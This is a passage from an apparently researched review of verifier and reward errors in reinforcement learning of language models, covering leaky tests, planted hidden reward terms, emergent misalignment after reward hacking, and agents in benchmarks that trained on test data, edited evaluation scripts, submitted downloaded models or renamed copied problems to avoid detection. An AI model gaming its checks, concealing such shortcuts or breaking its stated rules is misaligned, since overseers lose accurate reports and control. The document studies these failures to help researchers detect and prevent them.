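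Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

A larger test suite is a better reference than a small one, but a program that fails the extended tests is not necessarily wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 such rollouts and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. In the rest, the extended tests were mostly at fault, because they sometimes rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem did not allow. The estimated share of wrong programs started at 68.84% and fell as the review found more of these defects.

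The leaky tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points compared with the extended tests, but made almost no difference to what the policies could do. On 292 new problems, where both groups were scored with the extended tests, the policies trained with the stricter reward were ahead by 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). That interval is well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

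The policies did not learn to exploit the leak either. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, for 800 steps instead of 400. None of the 12 runs showed the share growing. This null result is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model but weaker for Meta's Llama model, where the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

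There was no growth even though, in about 12% to 14% of the groups where any rollout passed, every passing rollout was a false positive, so the update favoured only those programs. The wrong programs had little in common, so rewarding them did not give the policy a trick that would work on other problems. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong answers were different programs. A search of the rewarded code found no sign of deliberate cheating, and the starting models already made the same kinds of mistake.

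The experiment is good evidence that a small model can be trained on short exercises with somewhat weak tests without much harm. It doesn't show what would happen with a model that can detect that the tests are weak, and Zhang limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 synthesis helps explain this result. They divide errors into random and systematic ones. Random errors occur regardless of how an answer is written, so a policy cannot learn to trigger them. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer.

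Let a be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is:

J = 1 − a − b

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. Correct answers still earn more on average, so the policy improves, but the signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect checker. That figure is exact for training that subtracts the group's mean reward, but also dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes it. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average.

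Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But the formula is only a rough guide. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4.

Systematic errors can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one error at a time, so they could track both the reward and the true success rate. With the perfect checker, the success rate reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.

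| Error added to the checker | Effect on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| Gives the wrong reward at random | Slower progress, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | Slower progress to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Rises, then stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
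| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

False negatives did less damage because the policy learned to stop using the rejected format and kept improving. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. The advantages within most groups were then zero, so learning stopped.

The two keywords had different effects because of the behavior that came with each. A policy can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly. To include "python", however, it began writing small programs that it could not run and making up their output, so the reward reinforced a method that produced wrong answers.

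The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of collapse. A checker could cause a complete collapse even if it accepted very few wrong answers at first. In another test, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the error rate was strictly higher. A better predictor of the damage was the extra reward a habit earned multiplied by how often the policy showed that habit before training. The policy did not learn to exploit a keyword that earned the reward only half the time.

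Zhang's leaky tests are also systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time. But each test rewards a different mistake on a different problem, so no single habit would earn a model reward on many of them.

The evidence for this distinction is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen models can also improve when the rewards are bad. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's benchmark score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. A team that trains such a model can't conclude from a higher benchmark score that its scoring code works.

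### Policies that found the weak point

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a checker that a policy could exploit on every task. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and shows which trains go east. The policy has to find the rule, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tested only whether the policy's rule gave the right direction for the listed trains, so a policy could pass by copying out the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west."

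The researchers also built a stricter checker that renames the trains before applying the rule, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. A gap between the two scores opened partway through training with the loose checker and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the strict one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an even clearer case in a language model, where the reward rose while correctness fell.

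Helff and colleagues found the same shortcut in released models. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at its low reasoning setting, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule by naming individual cars. Older models such as GPT-4o never did this. The researchers attribute the shortcut to training with automatic checkers. Their own experiment supports this, but outsiders do not know exactly how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

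A policy at Meta found a more unusual exploit. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. The verifier compares the agent's actions with the correct ones. Details such as the identity of an email must match exactly, but a judge model decides whether free text means the same as the reference. In search tasks, the only action that counts is the agent's final message to the user, so the reward depends heavily on the judge.

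When Froger and colleagues used this verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent began to fill its final messages with increasingly complicated code. In their example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It promised the result in its message but then wrote a long series of nested commands and no name, and the judge accepted it. They solved the problem by adding a general check of the message's style.

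The Gaia2 verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. These results are excellent, but like leaderboard scores, they describe a fixed set of answers rather than the new ones a policy produces in training. The researchers also tested the verifier on correct solutions they had deliberately changed, but this could catch only the problems they had anticipated.

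A policy's earlier training affects what it finds in scoring code. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) let models either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that tested the answer. They report that if about 1% of the examples in earlier training showed such tampering, it could return and grow during reinforcement learning. By Gupta and Joshi's count, this happened in two of six models, both from the Qwen family, and their true success rate collapsed. Without the bad examples, two of eight models still learned to cheat, but their true success rate only levelled off. The examples seem to have made the cheating more damaging, but too few models were tested to tell whether the examples also made it more common.

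### A hidden term in the reward

Someone who publishes scoring code can also plant a weak point. The simplest way is to add a small bonus for something that the description does not mention. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a series of experiments with such a bonus. Most of the tasks asked for a short text that met a list of requirements, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and only lower-case letters. The scoring code checked these requirements and also looked for a secret word, often "silver". It combined the two results like this:

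reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

The visible score measures how well the text meets the requirements. The hidden score is 1 if the text contains the secret word and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the hidden score.

Suppose w is 0.1. A text that scores 0.80 on the requirements and lacks the word gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. A slightly worse text, with a visible score of 0.78, gets 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 = 0.802 if it contains the word, so the update favours the worse text. At this weight, including the word raises the reward by the same amount as adding about 0.11 to the visible score.

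When the visible scores are equal, a w of 0.001 works as well as one of 0.1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Prime Intellect first asked how common a word must be before training can amplify it. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to write a story about an ancient forest, with a different secret word in each run.

| Secret word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
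|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rare words took longer to spread, but all of them did. The table supports a weaker claim than Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity makes a hidden reward safe. All the percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in only one. The true rates of the rarest words are therefore very uncertain. A model can also easily produce a single word by accident. With 128 stories per step, even a word found in one of every 640 stories turns up about every five steps. More complicated behaviour may never appear, and even a deliberately planted habit can be too weak to grow, as in one of Lai and colleagues' runs.

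The difficulty of the visible task also had a large effect. The company kept the prompts and the secret word the same and changed only how the code calculated the visible score.

| How a text earned its visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half of the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Meet the single easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
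| Meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The secret word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible for the model, and fairly fast when it was trivial. In both cases the visible scores were nearly all the same, so the hidden bonus accounted for most of the difference between texts. When the model could still improve at the real task, the visible scores also varied, so the bonus accounted for less of the difference. This explanation fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. It also means that a team can unknowingly make a hidden term more effective by choosing tasks that are too hard or too easy for its model.

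Prime Intellect also told the model not to use the letter "v", which rules out the secret word, "silver". Surprisingly, the word spread more easily under this rule. So many English words contain a "v" that the model could hardly ever follow the rule, even without "silver". The visible score stopped rising, and the bonus was the only remaining way to earn more. An engineer who adds a rule against a known exploit should therefore check that the policy can follow the rule and still do the task.

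Warnings in the prompt did not help either. An instruction to avoid metals and metallic colours made "silver" spread sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64. The company suspects that mentioning metals promoted the word more than the "do not" suppressed it. The same instruction had a smaller effect in a 3-billion-parameter model, where "silver" spread after 53 steps instead of 66. That model did not pick up the habit within 100 steps when the prompt gave it permission to pursue any scoring pattern.

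A hidden term can change more than the word it rewards. "Tuesday" is out of place in a fairy-tale forest, and as the word became more common, the stories became more like adventures. The share that mentioned iron rose by 20 percentage points and the share with "seven" by 12, while crystals and lanterns became rarer. "Copper" fits such a story easily, and rewarding it changed almost nothing else. An attacker's bonus would therefore be harder to notice if it suited the task.

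Prime Intellect's experiments used only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and tested only one kind of hack, the presence of a word. The speed depends on w, so the step counts do not carry over to other runs. Many comparisons appear to rest on single runs, which makes differences of a few steps unreliable. But the main run cost only $0.64 and took 30 minutes, so other researchers can easily check the results.

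### Habits that spread beyond the task

A policy that learns to cheat on programming tests may also change in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned reward hacking in coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the basic effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

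Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution could not pass. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The models became more willing to do such things at about the point in training when they started to cheat. There was no such change in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

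The effect depended on how the prompt described the cheating. When the prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but they behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the models pick up bad behaviour because they associate it with cheating, not because of the reward alone. Another replication found no measurable benefit from this kind of prompt, so it is not a dependable remedy.

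Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that had not been trained on these documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

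These experiments are an extreme case, because cheating was the only way to earn a reward and the prompt explained how to do it. In Zhang's experiment the wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and nothing in them would teach a policy that it is a cheat. Zhang did not test for wider misbehaviour, but a borrowed environment that accepts ordinary mistakes probably carries less risk of it than one that rewards obvious tricks. The patch with the table of answers shows that public training data also contains some obvious tricks.

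A reward can also spread a harmless habit across a company's products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as for everyone else.

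OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. Staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward tended to be higher for answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. In effect, the reward had a hidden term that its developers had neither intended nor known about.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also grew without them, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread the habit. The company reused some of the model's answers as examples to imitate, and many of those answers mentioned the creatures.

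According to OpenAI, its staff looked into the goblins in November and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after a larger increase in GPT-5.4. Lai and colleagues instead credit a leaked prompt with exposing the faulty reward. The public learned of the problem later. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, Wired first reported on an instruction in the company's coding tool telling the model not to talk about goblins, and OpenAI then published its explanation.

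OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had after OpenAI retired that personality.

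## When an AI agent chooses the reward

Some teams now give the whole job of improving a model to an AI agent, a language model that can write code, run programs and browse the web. Given a goal, such as raising a small model's maths score, the agent decides which data to use, how to train the model and, if it uses reinforcement learning, what to reward. It can test several downloaded scorers before choosing one.

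An engineer who picks a bad scorer usually has to deal with the problems in the resulting model, whereas an agent's work normally ends when it reports a result. An agent can also try many more combinations than a person would. Both differences matter most if the agent also decides how to calculate the result it reports.

### Why the most lenient scorer wins

Suppose a policy answers 50% of a set of maths questions correctly, and training would raise this to 60%. The agent finds three answer checkers on a hub. The strict one never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 20% of the correct ones. The lenient one accepts every correct answer and also 20% of the wrong ones. The balanced one makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time. If p is the true success rate, and a and b are again the shares of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, the average score is:

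score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers, 1 − a − b, is 0.8 for all three checkers. If their errors are random, none is clearly better for training, but they give very different results.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Score before training | Score after training | True success rate after training |
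|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% | 20% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Lenient | 20% | 0% | 60% | 68% | 60% |

The lenient checker gives a score 20 points higher than the strict one, although the three policies are equally good. Changing the checker also raises the reported score more than training does. An agent that switched from the strict checker to the lenient one without any training would report 60%, while an agent that kept the strict checker and improved the policy would report 48%.

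An agent that tries all three checkers and keeps the run with the highest score will end up with the lenient one, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Judging the agent by the gain in score would help, because the gain is 8 points with every checker. But this only works if the same checker produces both the starting and final scores, and the policy can't exploit it. With a flaw like the one that rewarded any answer containing "python", the score could rise a lot while the policy got worse.

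A held-out evaluation removes much of the agent's incentive to choose a lenient checker. Someone else keeps a separate set of questions and an accurate checker where the agent can't read or change them, and judges the agent only by the policy's score on those questions. Choosing any of the three checkers then leads to the same score of 60%, so the agent gains nothing from leniency. It also has a reason to avoid an exploitable checker, because the damage to the policy would lower the score.

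The agent still has no incentive to avoid flaws that the held-out questions don't test, so a maths test would not discourage it from using a reward model that favours one brand or contains a backdoor. The evaluation may also share the scorer's errors, for example if both rely on the same judge model. An agent that can request results repeatedly can keep the best one, even if it was due to luck. If the questions are public, the agent can look up the answers and train the policy on them.

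### Ten hours, one GPU and the open web

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they can't choose the final scorer but are otherwise almost completely free. Each agent received a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, and a benchmark to improve it on. The agent had one Nvidia H100 GPU, ten hours and unrestricted internet access, but no starter code or training data. The four base models had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks covered maths, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means turning a request into a correct command for another program.

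The agent could run the evaluation script during its work. Its instructions forbade it to change the script, train on the benchmark's test data or submit a model that it had not trained from the given base. Afterwards, a judge model checked the agent's code for test data in the training set (contamination) and for forbidden models. If it found either, the run received the untrained model's score.

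The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Scores have risen quickly since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *ANDES* (2026), which describes a tool for generating training data, reports 33.4% for an agent using that tool. The agent ran on GLM-4.7, which had scored no higher than the untrained models in the original study.

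Agents began to cheat in the early trials, when the instructions were simpler. OpenAI's Codex agent edited the evaluation framework's code to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added the judge. All the agents showed that they knew the contamination rule, and one Claude agent corrected itself before using the wrong version of a model.

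Contamination continued anyway when Rank and colleagues extended the study to more agents, and the judge raised 23 flags against five of them. The simplest and most common method was to load the benchmark from Hugging Face and train on it. Other agents copied test questions into their own scripts and called them synthetic examples. Some studied the evaluation and wrote training data to match. Opus 4.6, for instance, looked up the numbers of the function-calling questions its policy had failed and generated examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 took the themes and grading criteria from the health benchmark's files. After several failed training attempts, it also submitted Qwen's own finished model as its work.

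Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The evidence for this is weak. Opus 4.6 had three times as many chances to be caught as Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, because it ran three times on each combination of model and benchmark and they ran only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The judge can also be wrong, and it was instructed to treat data of unclear origin as forbidden.

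### Carelessness and deliberate gaming

The flags cover very different behaviour. On Hugging Face, the function-calling benchmark BFCL has a subset named "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on this subset, apparently because it assumed from the name that it was training data, a mistake a hurried engineer could easily make. In other cases, the agent's own notes show that it knew what it was doing.

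| What the agent did | What it seems to have known |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on the BFCL "train" subset | Probably did not realise that it held the test questions |
| Opus 4.6 used a public dataset with problems derived from the HumanEval programming test | Unclear, since this kind of overlap is hard to spot |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with an OpenAI key meant only for the evaluation | Had acknowledged the ban over four hours earlier, but may have lost it from its working memory |
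| MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a science test, ten times over | Wrote in a comment that the aim was to overfit to the test |
| Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added a suffix to the function names | The renaming made the copying harder to detect |
| Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's finished model | Admitted this in a note in its script |

An agent can also knowingly break a rule without hiding that it did so. MiniMax and Kimi did not hide their explanations. In another run, Gemini 3 Pro changed a setting in its finished model to trick the evaluation script into using a different chat template, then told the user about it in its final message. Of the cases in the table, only the renamed functions look like concealment.

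Careless and deliberate overlap have the same effect on the reported score but need different remedies. Accurate labels and an automatic search for overlapping questions would prevent many careless mistakes, but an agent that renames functions may also try to evade the search. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also produced one of the study's most impressive results when it trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That run presumably passed the judge's check, but the agent's record on this benchmark is a reason for caution.

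Human researchers have trouble with contamination too. *RSI-Prime* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to be a better agent for this kind of work, and discloses that the training data included material related to HumanEval, one of the tests. The paper uses version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, which has six benchmarks and no longer includes BFCL.

An agent could choose a lenient scorer by mistake or on purpose. It might trust a description of a maths checker as robust and never test the checker with wrong answers, or it might notice that one checker gives higher scores and pick it for that reason. Someone who looks only at the finished training run often cannot tell which happened.

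### How often agents take a shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use a shortcut when they could also do the work properly. The agent had to write a program that predicts a result from 50 measurements, and it could check its score on a public test set. The researchers also kept a hidden test set on which the shortcut did not work.

In the first task, the data came from recurring sources, such as users or devices. An agent could look up a source's average result in the training data instead of learning how the measurements relate to the result. This worked well on the public test, which had the same sources, but failed on the hidden test, where every source was new. In the second task, the training data contained near-copies of the public test cases. In the third, the labels were set by coin flips, so an agent could reliably score above 50% only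 by fitting its program to the public test's labels.

Seven agents did 180 runs each, and two judge models assessed whether each final program relied on a shortcut. On average, they flagged reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% for recurring sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

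Some of these runs are not clearly cheating. Using a user's past results to predict the next one is normal practice if the same users will return, and the basic instructions did not rule it out. The judges were also told to count a program as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led to the shortcut, so the 57.1% includes agents that did not intend to cheat.

In the other half of the experiment, the instructions explicitly warned against gains from duplicated data or overlapping sources. The rate was 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but the change was small or uncertain for most of the other models.

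Many agents also recognised the shortcut. Another model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges had marked as reward hacking. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a good method. In 16.6%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the program anyway. Among matched pairs of runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the warning, the warning raised the share that questioned the method from 9.7% to 26.5%.

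Rules against specific kinds of cheating may work better than a general warning. In a preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues repeated part of PostTrainBench with Claude as the agent. With the original rules, they saw no cheating in four runs. When they removed the four rules against particular cheats, Claude cheated in four of five runs, and one of these reached 99.4% on HumanEval in two hours. The best run without cheating on the same base model reached 53.0% in ten hours. In another small test, asking the agent to log its experiments seemed to stop the cheating. But in the larger study, asking agents to judge whether each logged experiment was valid made no difference.

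An agent can also change the scoring code. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents a folder with a training script, an evaluation script and the data for one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising images or classifying film reviews. They asked the agents only to improve the score. The agents edited the evaluation in half of the runs. The logs showed no attempt to read the test data during training, though they could miss a file opened by a separate program.

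When Atinafu and Cohen calculated the score with a protected copy of the evaluation code, the edits no longer had any effect. The protection made a typical run 25% to 31% longer. A scripted attacker could still read the test answers. Only a set-up that also blocked access to the test data stopped both attacks.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The experiment used two small, old models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, and counted any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, even if the change was a mistake. Each model ran with two styles of agent and had a rate of exactly 50%, so one style may have edited the script every time and the other never.

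*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower rates in 13 stronger models. The tasks were longer data and programming jobs that an agent could complete honestly. Shortcuts included copying answers from the grader's files and inventing the results of a skipped step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same pretraining but much less reinforcement learning, did so in 0.6%. Simple changes, such as removing the agent's access to the grader's files, cut the rate of shortcuts by 87.7% without reducing the agents' success at the tasks.

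The two studies used different models, but the kind of shortcut probably explains part of the gap. Copying from a grader's file is obviously wrong, while looking up a user's average resembles ordinary data analysis. Choosing a lenient scorer is more like looking up the average, because comparing scorers is part of the job and there may be a reasonable case for each one. Thaman's low rates are therefore less reassuring about reward selection than they first appear. No published experiment seems to offer an agent several scorers and record which one it picks.

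Agents pursuing a score may also look beyond the resources they were given. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a cybersecurity benchmark reached solutions to the benchmark stored at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

### The rewards agents have actually used

The agents in PostTrainBench rarely used reinforcement learning, so most of them never had to choose a reward. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Only Claude agents used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and always after a round of supervised fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

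The agents' rewards were simple functions that extracted the policy's answer and checked whether it was correct. No agent used a learned reward model, even for creative writing and health advice, which can't be graded with a simple check. The agents searched Hugging Face for data instead, which *ANDES* also describes as the usual approach. So far, agents working on their own have been much more likely to bring in a bad dataset than a poisoned reward model.

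An agent that writes its own scoring code avoids the danger of a hostile uploader, but it still has an incentive to make the code lenient, which is a reason for someone else to approve it. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) took a small step in this direction with a set of tools and rules for agents that train models. An agent could use reinforcement learning only if recent test results supported it, and had to state which reward it used. Agents running on GPT-5.4 still mostly fine-tuned. They sometimes trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but only one of 35 such attempts improved the policy.

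With more time and hardware, agents have begun to rely on reinforcement learning. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and let them work as a team for 104 hours. Their starter code included the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, which took 40% of the available GPU time. The agents used rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether an answer was correct. Outside models were not allowed, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have preferred a downloaded reward model.

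The agents could see their results on six development tests but could not change the evaluator, and they did not know about a second, hidden set of six tests. The agents raised a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 15.9 to 67.3 on the development tests and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden ones. The hidden tests were harder, so the lower score on them is not a sign of cheating. The agents' model matched Qwen's own instruction-following version, which scored 66.5 on the development tests and 47.9 on the hidden ones.

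The fixed evaluator also gave the agents a reason to improve their training reward. One agent noticed that its policy often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next word, as it had to on five of the six development tests. GRPO did not correct this because it trained on answers generated with some randomness, which rarely got stuck. The agent generated a quarter of the training answers using the evaluator's method, so that the repetitive ones earned no reward. With this change and a new set of problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

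Some selection still occurred even with a protected evaluator. For 19 of the 23 promising models that the agents tested again, the first result was better than the average of the later ones. The difference averaged only 0.4 points, and the agents had repeated the tests because they noticed the problem.

The agents were less careful about the correctness of their training data. They removed 1,093 examples that the reward function could not score and fixed faults in format and difficulty, but rarely checked whether the reference answers were right. One agent noticed that some looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. Even a well-written checker will reject the policy's correct answers if the reference answers are wrong.

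## Testing a reward component before and during training

A team can find many of these faults before training starts. Checking how a reward model reacts to a suspicious trait, or whether an answer checker accepts nonsense, takes a few hours and little computing power. Other faults appear only when the policy starts to exploit the scorer, so some tests have to continue during training. Backdoors are the hardest to find because the tester does not know what to look for.

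### Pairs that differ in one trait

A team can test whether a reward model favours an irrelevant trait, such as flattery or mention of a brand name, by comparing its scores for pairs of responses that differ only in that trait. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) used this test in *Alignment Tampering* on a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward the word "AI".

Researchers trained a policy to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that repeatedly mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually chose the good ones. The comparisons recorded which response won but not why, so a reward model trained on them learned to give higher scores for the word "AI" as well as for quality.

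For the test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. It was instructed to keep the content, length and helpfulness the same but to use "AI" often in one of them.

| Reward model | Average score with "AI" | Average score without | Standard deviation | Pairs in which the "AI" response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased comparisons | 5.84 | 5.23 | 1.68 | 76.9% |
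| WARM, trained on the same comparisons | 3.44 | 2.80 | 0.97 | 96.8% |
| Skywork, public | 3.18 | 7.70 | 9.39 | 24.2% |
| URM, public | 8.96 | 10.53 | 2.43 | 12.9% |

The first two models have almost the same gap between their averages, about 0.6 points, but the second is far more consistent in its preference. WARM averages the weights of several reward models to make them harder to exploit, but this did not help here. Reward models use different scales, so the share of pairs is a better measure than the gap. The margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 pairs and about eight with 100.

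An unbiased reward model may score below 50% on this test. The four public reward models that Hahm and colleagues tried preferred the "AI" response in only 13% to 30% of pairs, presumably because forcing a word into a text makes it worse. A reward model that scored 50% would look neutral but would prefer the "AI" response much more often than these four did. A team should therefore run the same pairs through a few unrelated reward models before deciding what score is normal.

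A reward component that fails the test may have only a moderate effect on training. Hahm and colleagues also trained two ordinary policies with reward models built from the biased comparisons. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for a small Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for a small Llama model.

The test can detect only traits that somebody thought to test for. An exhaustive search of one-word answers can suggest some of these, but not a preference for a certain structure or argument. A reward model can also pass the test and still make the trait more common. The four public models all preferred responses without "AI" in the test pairs, yet when Hahm and colleagues used them to pick the best of several responses from the specially trained policy, the keyword became more common as the number of responses grew. That policy's "AI" responses were better than its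 others, and Skywork's model correctly scored them higher, with an average of −6.3 compared with −37.4.

A team can check for this by scoring a few thousand of its own policy's responses and comparing how often the trait occurs among the highest-scoring ones and among the rest. If the trait is more common among the highest-scoring responses even though the reward model passed the paired test, the problem probably comes from the policy. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the word and the quality, and it is unclear how often such links arise in normal training.

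### Feeding wrong answers to scoring code

The simplest way to test scoring code is to run it on answers whose correct grades the team already knows. Fuzzing, a standard way to look for software bugs, produces such answers automatically by altering inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applied fuzzing to reward code in June 2026. For a maths problem, its program takes the correct answer and writes variants of it, each labelled right or wrong. Examples include an equivalent fraction, a nearby wrong value, a response with two conflicting results, and a sentence that mentions the right number without giving a final answer. The program sends every variant to the checker under test and to a stricter one, then calculates the error rates and lists the answers that only the stricter checker rejected, so that an engineer can decide what to fix.

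Most of the study used checkers with deliberate bugs, which accepted 56% to 87% of the wrong answers. Those rates are weak evidence about real checkers because they depend on which bugs and variants the author chose. The results for existing open-source software are more useful. The maths checker math-verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right number but no marked final answer, so whether this is a fault depends on what the team asked the policy to write. A stricter checker based on the algebra library SymPy graded all 100 correctly. But it could parse only 76 of them, compared with 90 for math-verify, which suggests that it would reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

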